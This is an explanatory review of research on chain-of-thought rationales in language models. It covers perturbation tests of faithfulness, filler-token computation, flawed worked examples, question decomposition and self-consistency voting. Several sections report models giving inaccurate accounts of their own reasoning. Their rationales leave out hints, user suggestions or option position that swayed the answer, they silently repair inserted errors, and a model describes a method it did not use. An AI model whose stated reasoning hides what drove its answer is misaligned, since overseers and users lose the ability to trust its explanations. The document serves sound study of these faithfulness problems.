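# How prompting and training methods change the structure and faithfulness of chain-of-thought rationales

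## What rationales are and how their structure and faithfulness are measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Given a question, the model can answer immediately or first write out some working. Researchers call that working a rationale, or a chain of thought when it runs in steps. The rationale can change the answer that follows it, and often makes the answer more accurate on arithmetic and other multi-step problems.

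People also read rationales as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers make a central claim that depends on the rationale being a true account of the model's computation. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so. Whether a rationale is a true account is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how the model was prompted or trained to write it.

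Prompting is the simplest way to get a rationale. The user adds an instruction such as "think step by step", or a few worked examples, without changing the model. Sampling runs the same prompt many times, which gives different rationales because generation is random, and a program can then take a vote among their answers or pick one rationale. Distillation trains a model on text that another, usually stronger, model wrote. Preference training takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own rationales, and training reinforces whatever led to a high reward, which is often given just for a correct final answer. Developers mix these methods, which makes it hard to trace a pattern in a model's writing to any one of them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, four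 of which were trained with both reinforcement learning and ordinary training on example text.

### One question, three rationales

Tickets cost $8 each. Ana buys 3 and pays with $50. How much change does she get? A model might write any of these:

- 3 × 8 = 24, so the tickets cost $24. 50 − 24 = 26, so Ana gets $26.
- 3 × 8 = 24. Checking: 3 × 8 = 24. Checking again: 3 × 8 = 24. 50 − 24 = 26, so Ana gets $26.
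- Tickets cost $8 each, Ana buys 3 of them and she pays with $50. Therefore she gets $26.

All three rationales reach the right answer, but their structure differs. In the linked rationale at the top, the second step uses the 24 that the first step produced. This dependence is called a step link. It is visible in the text here, but in other rationales an annotator may have to infer it. Some researchers record all the links as a graph. The middle rationale has the same link plus redundancy, meaning steps that repeat earlier content or contribute nothing to the answer. The bare rationale at the bottom restates the question and gives 26 without any step that produces it, although the word "therefore" suggests there was one. Such phrasing is worth tracking separately because it can make a rationale look derived when it is not.

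Whether a step is redundant depends on the finished text. A check that confirms 24 adds nothing to the argument, but the same check would have been useful if the first line had contained 25 instead.

Existing scoring schemes make similar distinctions. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts the criteria for a good step into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Roughly, a step is grounded if it fits the facts of the question, valid if it is free of error, coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs, and useful if it helps to reach the answer. The repeated ticket check meets every criterion except utility. PRMBench, one of the benchmarks in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), likewise scores redundant steps under "simplicity" and logically invalid ones under "soundness".

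### Correct, convincing and faithful

People who call a rationale good may mean that its answer is correct, its steps are correct, it convinces a reader, or it reflects what produced the answer. A rationale can have any one of these properties and lack another.

Rationales that contain wrong steps often still reach the right answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares each step with a supplied context, reports that this happened in 49.5% of the rationales with at least one step untrue to the context. In some, the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to agree with the expected answer, and in others a later step corrected the error. Many such errors do not undermine the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 rationales that combined a right answer with a reasoning error. Eight of the errors were in an exploratory branch or were corrected in the text,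 seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the requested conclusion. Only two rationales lacked a valid argument for their answer. The proportions are imprecise with only 24 cases, but counting errors alone clearly overstates how often the argument fails.

The bare ticket rationale has a different fault. Every statement in it is true, but it leaves out the working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines gaps like this in mathematics. When models had to output a final answer with no working, the correct answer appeared among the most probable candidates at a noticeable rate. This happened more often for questions whose rationale had jumped to the answer, which suggests that memorised answers are one cause of the gaps.

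Before chain of thought, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided. They concluded that human judges should not rate faithfulness, because judges can only rate plausibility. They also doubted that any explanation would be strictly faithful and called for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

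*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a language model was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. The model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw only that one. Together they suggest that the model's choice depended largely on the option's position, which neither explanation mentions.

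A rationale can be faithful but wrong. If a model computes 3 × 8 = 25, writes that down, and subtracts to get $25, its rationale accurately records an incorrect calculation. Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful rationale: changing a step should matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion should come from the steps (causal dependence), the text should disclose every factor that mattered (completeness), and the reasoning should meet normal standards of correctness (soundness). They call the four jointly necessary, but also concede that soundness is not strictly required because a model can reason incorrectly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the validity of steps as a separate property and recommends checking it mechanically, such as by recomputing the arithmetic.

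Researchers can occasionally compare a model's rationale with its internal computation. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60 with a calculation path. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Inspecting a model this way is slow, so most studies use behavioural proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that each proxy rests on its own assumptions, that conclusions can differ between tasks and models, and that there is no settled way to validate the proxies.

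One common proxy for faithfulness measures disclosure. Young planted hints in multiple-choice questions and counted how often the rationale acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Another proxy measures dependence, which is whether the answer changes when the rationale does. A rationale can score well on one and badly on the other, since an answer may depend on every written step and also on a hint that no step mentions.

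### The four perturbation tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a set of perturbation tests that researchers still adapt. These tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its rationale by editing, cutting or replacing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from the AI company Anthropic. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, they sampled 100 rationales, split each into sentences (four on average) and counted each sentence as a step. After the rationale, they used a fixed prompt to ask for the single most likely answer.

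Early answering cuts the rationale off after each sentence in turn, starting with no rationale, and prompts the model for an answer each time. If the linked ticket rationale stops at "the tickets cost $24" and the model still answers $26, it did not need the written subtraction. The answer may have been fixed before the model wrote anything, or the model may have subtracted 24 from 50 internally, as the missing sentence would have described. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still be faithful, and that reasoning written before then may not be. The test also cannot distinguish a step the model ignored from one that was redundant. For example, cutting the second ticket check would leave the answer at 26 because the check was unnecessary.

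In a more intrusive test, called adding mistakes, another model rewrites one sentence of the rationale to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, 24% of those owners had at least four, and the model had to find what percentage of the whole population had at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%, and the model's continuation arrived at 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, the model picked 4.67%, so the rationale did influence the answer in this case.

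An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If someone changes the ticket sum to 3 × 8 = 25 and the model still concludes $26, the model may not have used the rationale, or it may have corrected the error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) annotated such recoveries by hand for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Sometimes the model identified the mistake and recalculated, and sometimes the right number reappeared without comment. They count only the silent recoveries as unfaithful, because they define faithfulness as whether the text gives a valid argument for the conclusion. All three models recovered more often when the inserted error was large (a number raised by 101 instead of 1). In GPT-4, the larger errors led to more open corrections and fewer silent ones, whereas in the other two models the increase was mainly in silent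 recoveries.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often each outcome occurred in Gemma-2-9B, using only questions the model had first answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94.5% of continuations recovered from the error without mentioning it, 1.6% corrected it explicitly and 3.9% carried it through to a wrong answer. On the harder tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 37.4%, 21.7% and 40.9%. The silent share of recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the instructions given to the model that labelled them. The share of errors carried through did not depend on those instructions, so it is the more reliable figure.

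A changed answer is stronger evidence because it shows that the edited step influenced the answer, but the rationale may still omit other influences.

Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of a rationale carries information that no human reader would notice. A model without access to the question rewords the opening of the rationale, and the original model writes the rest. Rewording the whole rationale would prove little, because the last sentence nearly always states the answer. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the benefit of a rationale did not come from its particular phrasing. A drop in accuracy would not have been proof of hidden information, since a paraphrase can also lose content. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran versions of the four tests on four open models. Their paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as their inserted mistakes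 did, and they came to treat paraphrase as a form of corruption. Even when phrasing does not affect the model's accuracy, it may still matter to readers. For example, "Therefore she gets $26" may persuade more people than "she gets $26" without being more useful to the model.

The last test replaces the rationale with filler, a row of "..." tokens that gives the model as many tokens to compute over but contains no reasoning. If filler raised accuracy, some of the benefit of a rationale might come from computation that is not expressed in its words. In 2023, filler did not raise accuracy, and on two tasks accuracy fell slightly.

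That result no longer holds for newer models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave filler to DeepSeek V3, a large open model. Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a rise from 45% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics. Brauer and colleagues also copied the model's internal states at the filler positions from one question into another, and the second question's output shifted towards the first question's answer. The model was therefore using the filler positions for computation that affected its output. A current model may use the text of a readable rationale in the same way, so the rationale could be true and useful but still leave out part of the computation.

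### How far answers depend on the text

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted rationales and plotted how often the model still gave its original answer against how much of the rationale came before the edit. Their score is the area above this curve, so a score of zero means that no edit changed the answer.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
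|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
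| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer in under 10% of cases on the three science tasks and in over 60% on AQuA. A model's answers can depend on its rationales without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA the answers depended heavily on rationales that added about one point of accuracy, and on HellaSwag the rationales made the model less accurate.

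The same researchers then compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a rationale. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter model. They concluded that faithfulness falls as models grow on most of the tasks, though they had measured only how much the answer depends on the rationale.

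Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three other model families and found a flaw in the measure. Weak models often favour one letter, whatever the question, and so give the same answer twice for reasons unrelated to the rationale. The correction is a ratio:

normalised score = (share of answers unchanged by adding a rationale) ÷ (share of letter choices unchanged by shuffling the options)

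After this correction, the small models looked far less unfaithful. The trend with size remained in Llama 2. But the corrected score also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, up from 0.025), and Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy is very informative about faithfulness.

On a task that requires written steps, model size has the opposite effect. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, then replaced one written state with a possible but wrong one. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the edit 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. No capable model in the study beat chance on four or more swaps without writing them down. On MMLU, by contrast, which relies heavily on recall, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that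 the larger the model, the earlier in the rationale a classifier can identify the final answer from the model's internal states.

These results are consistent with each other if models depend more on the rationale when they cannot reach the answer without it. Comparing languages provides a further test, since models know less in languages with little training text. On knowledge questions, Resck and colleagues found that a one-word mistake in the rationale shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The ticket question is so easy that most current models could probably output 26 with no working. In that case, all three rationales would appear to have no effect on the answer under these tests, however different their structure.

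Ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from the rationales of 16 recent models to measure how much the answer depended on each step. The general-purpose models scored under 18%, while o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, scored 88% on GSM8K. Yet when Jia and Mu inserted errors into the rationales of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained to reason with reinforcement learning, fewer of the errors carried through to the answer than in their other models. A model's answer can depend on its steps even when the model is good at correcting errors in them, so a removal test and a corruption test can rank the same models in opposite orders.

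## Changing the prompt: flawed examples, sub-questions and requests to justify each step

Users of earlier language models often got a rationale by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a rationale and an answer. This raised accuracy, perhaps because the examples showed the model how to reason. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by giving models examples with invalid reasoning.

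Wang and colleagues mainly used text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The prompt contained eight worked examples for 800 GSM8K questions, and four for Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that require combining several facts. In one arithmetic example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The final answer is still right, but the steps do not support it. The researchers rewrote every example by hand in this way.

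On GSM8K the model scored 48.5% with examples containing valid reasoning, 39.5% with invalid reasoning and 15.4% with examples that gave only answers. The model did not copy the faulty reasoning in its own rationales. When its final answer was right, its steps were almost always valid too, and they looked the same as those it wrote after valid examples.

Wang and colleagues summarise this as keeping over 80–90% of the performance. That is accurate for the raw scores, but the model scored 15.4% without any rationale, so the invalid examples preserved about 73% of the gain. Of the 196 questions that the model answered correctly with only one of the two prompts, it got 134 right with the valid examples and 62 with the invalid ones. Wang and colleagues treat the 62 as a sign that validity has little to do with output quality, but a ratio of two to one clearly favours valid reasoning.

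### Relevance and coherence

The invalid examples still shared two properties with valid ones. They had relevance, meaning that the rationale used material from its own question, such as Leah, her sister, chocolates, 32 and 42. They also had coherence, meaning that nothing appeared before the things it depended on.

To remove relevance and coherence separately, Wang and colleagues went back to the valid examples and divided each rationale into the numbers or names used in the reasoning and the wording around them. They made the numbers irrelevant by replacing 32, 42 and 35 with random values and redoing the sums, which gave 19 + 31 = 50 and 50 − 29 = 21. They made the wording irrelevant by taking sentences from an unrelated solution, so that a rationale about the length of Patricia's hair followed the question about chocolates. To remove coherence, they shuffled the numbers or the phrases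 among their positions.

They also scored the rationales that the model then wrote. For GSM8K, the score (F1) combines the share of the reference solution's intermediate numbers that appear in the rationale with the share of the rationale's intermediate numbers that appear in the reference. For Bamboogle, the score is the share of the necessary intermediate names that the rationale mentions.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K rationale score | Bamboogle answer score | Bamboogle rationale score |
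|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | – | 20.6 | – |
| Valid rationales | 48.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 43.9 | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| Shuffled numbers or names | 35.8 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers or names | 27.5 | 26.2 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| Shuffled wording | 25.8 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 40.4 |
| Both components shuffled | 23.1 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
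| Both components irrelevant | 11.0 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 36.8 |

The model did worse on GSM8K with fully irrelevant rationales in the prompt than with no rationales. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the resulting outputs and found that 15 had strayed from the question, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs. When the examples had shuffled wording, 14 of 20 outputs were also out of order. So the model imitated irrelevance and disorder from the examples, although it had not imitated invalid arithmetic.

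Their explanation is that the model had already learned to do this kind of reasoning in training, and the examples mostly taught it a format: write several steps, use the material in the question, and put each step after whatever it depends on. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on rationales for both kinds of task, fits this account, since its GSM8K accuracy stayed between 63.8% and 65.8% whatever was wrong with the rationales in the prompt. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was in between. Invalid reasoning lowered its accuracy by only 3 points, but irrelevant rationales lowered it from 54.5% to 16.2%.

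Some conditions changed more than one thing. Replacing the numbers also changed the example's final answer to 21, which is wrong, whereas the invalid rationale kept the right answer. Some of the damage from irrelevant numbers may therefore come from the wrong answers. Wrong answers cannot explain all the damage from irrelevant content, because irrelevant wording kept the correct answer of 39 and still lowered the score by about 16 points. Shuffling also makes statements false, for example by leaving 42 chocolates after the sisters have eaten 35.

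*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, a survey by Yu, He and colleagues (2023), concluded that coherence should come first if an example cannot be fully correct. The figures give more support to relevance, at least on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 37.5 points when relevance was lost entirely and by 25.4 when everything was out of order. The survey also defines coherence as never using information that earlier steps lack. By that definition, the unexplained 6 makes the invalid chocolate rationale incoherent as well.

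None of these scores measures faithfulness, since Wang and colleagues ran no perturbation tests on the model's own rationales.

### Flawed examples in newer models

The invalid reasoning in Wang and colleagues' prompts had little effect partly because they used few examples. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on examples with false rationales and correct answers. They swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in GSM8K, and shifted dates by 30 days in a calendar task. With four or five examples, accuracy hardly changed. With 40, it fell by about half on both tasks but stayed fairly stable on a coin-flip task with only two possible answers. A model can evidently learn bad reasoning from a prompt, but it needs more than a few examples.

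In the same experiments, worked examples changed the models' phrasing. The models used more connecting words such as "so" and "therefore", and fewer verbs, than after the instruction "Let's think step by step", even when the examples came from a different kind of task, such as sports questions. Some examples from other tasks also raised mathematics accuracy nearly as much as mathematical ones. Relevance can still matter here, because the sports rationales fit the sports questions. The model may pick up that a rationale should match its question, whatever the topic.

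Strong models may barely use the examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that correct examples generally gave the Qwen2.5 models no advantage over a plain instruction to reason step by step. An apparent advantage on GSM8K came from the scoring script, which took the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, the models tended to put the answer in a box, and the script often missed it. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still benefited from examples. If a model ignores its examples, testing it with flawed ones can't show which properties of a rationale matter.

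A direct repeat of the 2022 experiment on reasoning models, with invalid steps and correct answers, seems to be missing. Research from 2025 instead asks whether correct examples help these models, and the results conflict:

- Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models examples written by DeepSeek-R1 for closely similar problems. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked the same.
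- Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, report that five examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 10% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. They also cut the average number of "reflections", such as sentences starting with "Wait", from 414.2 to 2.56 per question.

The baselines may explain part of the conflict. When Ge and colleagues gave no examples or instruction, many responses on another mathematics benchmark contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so the examples may have helped simply by getting the model to start reasoning. The drop in reflections still suggests that a prompt can remove a lot of redundancy from a reasoning model's output.

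Two other experiments come closer to testing flawed examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes one in which DeepSeek-R1 was given sentiment examples with wrong labels. The model's rationales became longer, and were longest when 75% of the labels were wrong, so the wrong labels did affect its output. But the examples had errors in their answers, not in their reasoning.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did damage the reasoning, but in training data rather than in a prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematical rationales, which raised its average score on four benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. Rationales that ended in wrong answers still raised it to 63.1%, and correct rationales with 70% of their digits randomised raised it to 62.0%. Shuffling all the steps removed the benefit (56.1%). This agrees with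 the 2022 finding that order can matter more than correctness, but only within limits, since randomising every digit reduced the score to 2.7%. The wrong-answer condition is also milder than the chocolate example, because a rationale with a wrong final answer can contain many valid steps.

### Answering sub-questions first

A prompt can also change the form of the rationale. In question decomposition, the model breaks the question into simpler ones, answers those, and uses the results to answer the original. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of this method with an ordinary rationale.

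In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and answers one after another in a single context. For the ticket problem, it might write "What do three tickets cost?" and answer $24, then write "How much of $50 is left after spending $24?" and answer $26. The second sub-question includes the $24 from the first answer, which makes the link between the two steps explicit.

In factored decomposition, the model sees the full question and writes a list of sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others. It answers the sub-questions that can already be answered, each in a fresh context without the original question. It then inserts the answers into the remaining sub-questions and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough information. Finally, it receives a new prompt containing the original question and all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses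 its final answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separate contexts to block hidden influences. If a user writes "I think the answer is B", that remark does not appear in the fresh context where the model answers a sub-question. They tested an Anthropic assistant model on 1,200 questions from four multiple-choice tasks, two of which require multi-step reasoning. They adapted their perturbation tests from those of Lanham and colleagues, and also tried to bias the model, either by suggesting a wrong answer or by making A the correct option in every worked example.

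| Measure | Ordinary rationale | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the rationale short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example's answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

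Answering sub-questions in separate contexts did better than an ordinary rationale on every faithfulness measure, though Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the 2.1-point gain in the last row to noise. Wrong suggestions still had some effect, probably because the model could see them when writing the sub-questions and giving the final answer. None of the methods produced rationales that mentioned the suggestion.

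Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary rationale. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no rationale, and an ordinary rationale added 6.3 points, so factored decomposition lost about two-thirds of that gain. One source of error was sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a sub-question without fixing it.

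Decomposition in a single context has a less clear benefit. Compared with an ordinary rationale, it made the answer three times as likely to change after a mistake in the reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it also made the model more likely to follow a wrong suggestion without mentioning it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it as more faithful overall because they averaged the measures on a common scale, and they say they have no view on which measure matters most. Someone worried about undisclosed influences could reasonably prefer the ordinary rationale.

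Part of the rise in sensitivity to mistakes may also come from the format. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 150 commonsense questions. Accuracy was 82% with an intact rationale, 83% with an error in the second-to-last step, and 10% when the rationale gave a conflicting answer. The model's answer depended mostly on the text that stated the answer, and little on the reasoning before it. Sub-answers are short statements of the facts that decide the question, so a mistake inserted into one is more likely to change a deciding fact than a mistake inserted into ordinary prose. That would explain why decomposition within a single context greatly increased sensitivity to mistakes but hardly changed sensitivity to cutting.

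The evidence comes from one 2023 model, using carefully prepared worked examples and a separate preference model that picked the best of five samples. But separate contexts improved results on quite different kinds of tests, so the format is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

### Asking why each step is needed

A cheaper idea is to ask the model to make its steps count. Basu and Chakraborty tried this in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, using two scores based on the individual sentences of a rationale. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead the model to the same answer when it sees only that step. They combine these as

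step-level reasoning capacity = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If two of six steps each change the answer when removed, and one of the six is enough on its own to produce the answer, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 0.28. A score near 1 means that every step is needed and none is enough on its own.

Basu and Chakraborty tested two prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with 100 film-review excerpts, which the model had to label positive or negative. In one prompt, they asked the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. The other prompt, "Break down the key sentiment indicators one by one", raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. They conclude that "faithfulness cannot be prompted into existence".

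The justification prompt seems to have achieved little. Its 1.3-point gain is smaller than the variation in the baseline, since the standard prompt gave 14.1% in one comparison, 11.9% in the other and 10.8% in the main experiment with 500 reviews. However, the prompt may also have lowered the necessity score by encouraging repetition. If a model writes that "slow" is negative and then explains why that matters, the point appears twice. Deleting either sentence leaves the other, so necessity can fall even if the model relies on the point. Sufficiency improved, falling from 96% to 89%. Under the paper's formula, that roughly triples the combined score, from about 0.006 to 0.017, although both values are close to zero.

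The second prompt is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. It raised necessity by 8.7 points, an increase of almost three-quarters, which exceeds the 5-point limit Basu and Chakraborty set for a robust result. With 100 reviews, the margin of error on that rise is somewhere between 3 and 10 points, depending on how similarly the steps within one review behave, so the rise is probably real but not certain. The 19-point fall in accuracy is much larger than chance would explain.

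That fall suggests one explanation for the increase in necessity, which counts any change of answer, including a change from wrong to right. If the new prompt led the model to write a misleading step about some reviews, deleting that step could restore the correct answer and count as evidence of necessity. If necessity stayed at 11.9% for the 76 reviews that the model got right, it would have to be about 48% for the 24 that it got wrong to produce the overall figure, which is plausible for a model that can label most reviews correctly without a rationale. Reporting the two groups separately would settle the matter. Even if this explanation is right, the written steps influenced those answers, which is what necessity is meant to detect, but the prompt would have increased that influence by making the rationale worse.

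The task also makes high necessity difficult to achieve. The model can still see the review in both tests, including the one meant to isolate a single step. DeepSeek-V3.2 labels these reviews about as well without a rationale as with one, so it can ignore the remaining steps and reread the review. Basu and Chakraborty show the size of this effect with artificial reviews, where DeepSeek's necessity was 8% when a review contained one clear cue and 28% when it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. This difference is larger than the change from either prompt, but the researchers did not try the prompts on the conflicting reviews.

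The experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, that two prompts failed to make one model depend heavily on its steps in a task where it hardly needed them. Basu and Chakraborty list their reliance on a fixed prompt as a limitation of the wider study and accept that other prompts might produce different behaviour. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found evidence that some do, since changing only the format of the rationale tripled the effect of an inserted mistake and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

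## Self-consistency: voting over many sampled rationales

Self-consistency runs the same prompt many times and returns the answer that the most rationales reach. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They expected a hard problem to have several valid routes to its one right answer, and mistakes to lead to different wrong answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term more broadly for any required relation between a model's outputs, such as giving the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses.

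### Sampling and counting answers

Before 2022, researchers usually obtained a rationale by greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable token at each position. This gives one rationale per question. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens appear. Temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. Their method has three steps:

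1. Give the model the question after a few worked examples, and sample N rationales, each ending in an answer.
2. Extract the answers. In arithmetic tasks, a script took the first number after "The answer is".
3. Return the most common answer.

As a formula:

chosen answer = the value of a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here aᵢ is the answer from sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer matches a, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the text of the rationales.

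An answer's share of the votes estimates the total probability of all the rationales that end in that answer. Suppose one wrong rationale has a 20% chance of appearing, and ten correct ones have a 6% chance each. The most probable single rationale is wrong, but 60% of samples give the right answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's average probability per token. This barely changed accuracy on GSM8K (74.1%, compared with 74.4% for unweighted votes), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong samples.

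In the main experiments, the researchers took 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten repeats. With Google's PaLM-540B, replacing greedy decoding with voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA and from 85.2% to 88.7% on ARC Challenge. A 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Voting also more than offset the loss from flawed worked examples. When they put random numbers in the examples' rationales, the accuracy of LaMDA-137B on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, and voting then raised it to 23.4%.

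Newer models gain less from self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that accuracy levels off after a few samples and sometimes falls at high sample counts. It attributes the falls to noise on problems the models could already solve. That is doubtful, because extra votes generally make the model's most probable answer more likely to win. If the falls are more than chance, they more likely come from questions where the most probable answer is wrong.

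### When voting raises or lowers accuracy

Take five independent samples that are each right 60% of the time, and suppose that all wrong samples give the same wrong answer. The right answer wins if three, four or five samples give it:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting over five samples therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3%, and 21 samples would raise it to about 83%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 31.7% with five samples and about 17% with 21, because the wrong answer is more probable.

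The right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. With five samples, if the wrong answers all differ and ties are broken at random, the right answer wins 54% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same, it wins 16% of the time. The guide also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, but this can't hold for questions where a wrong answer is the most probable.

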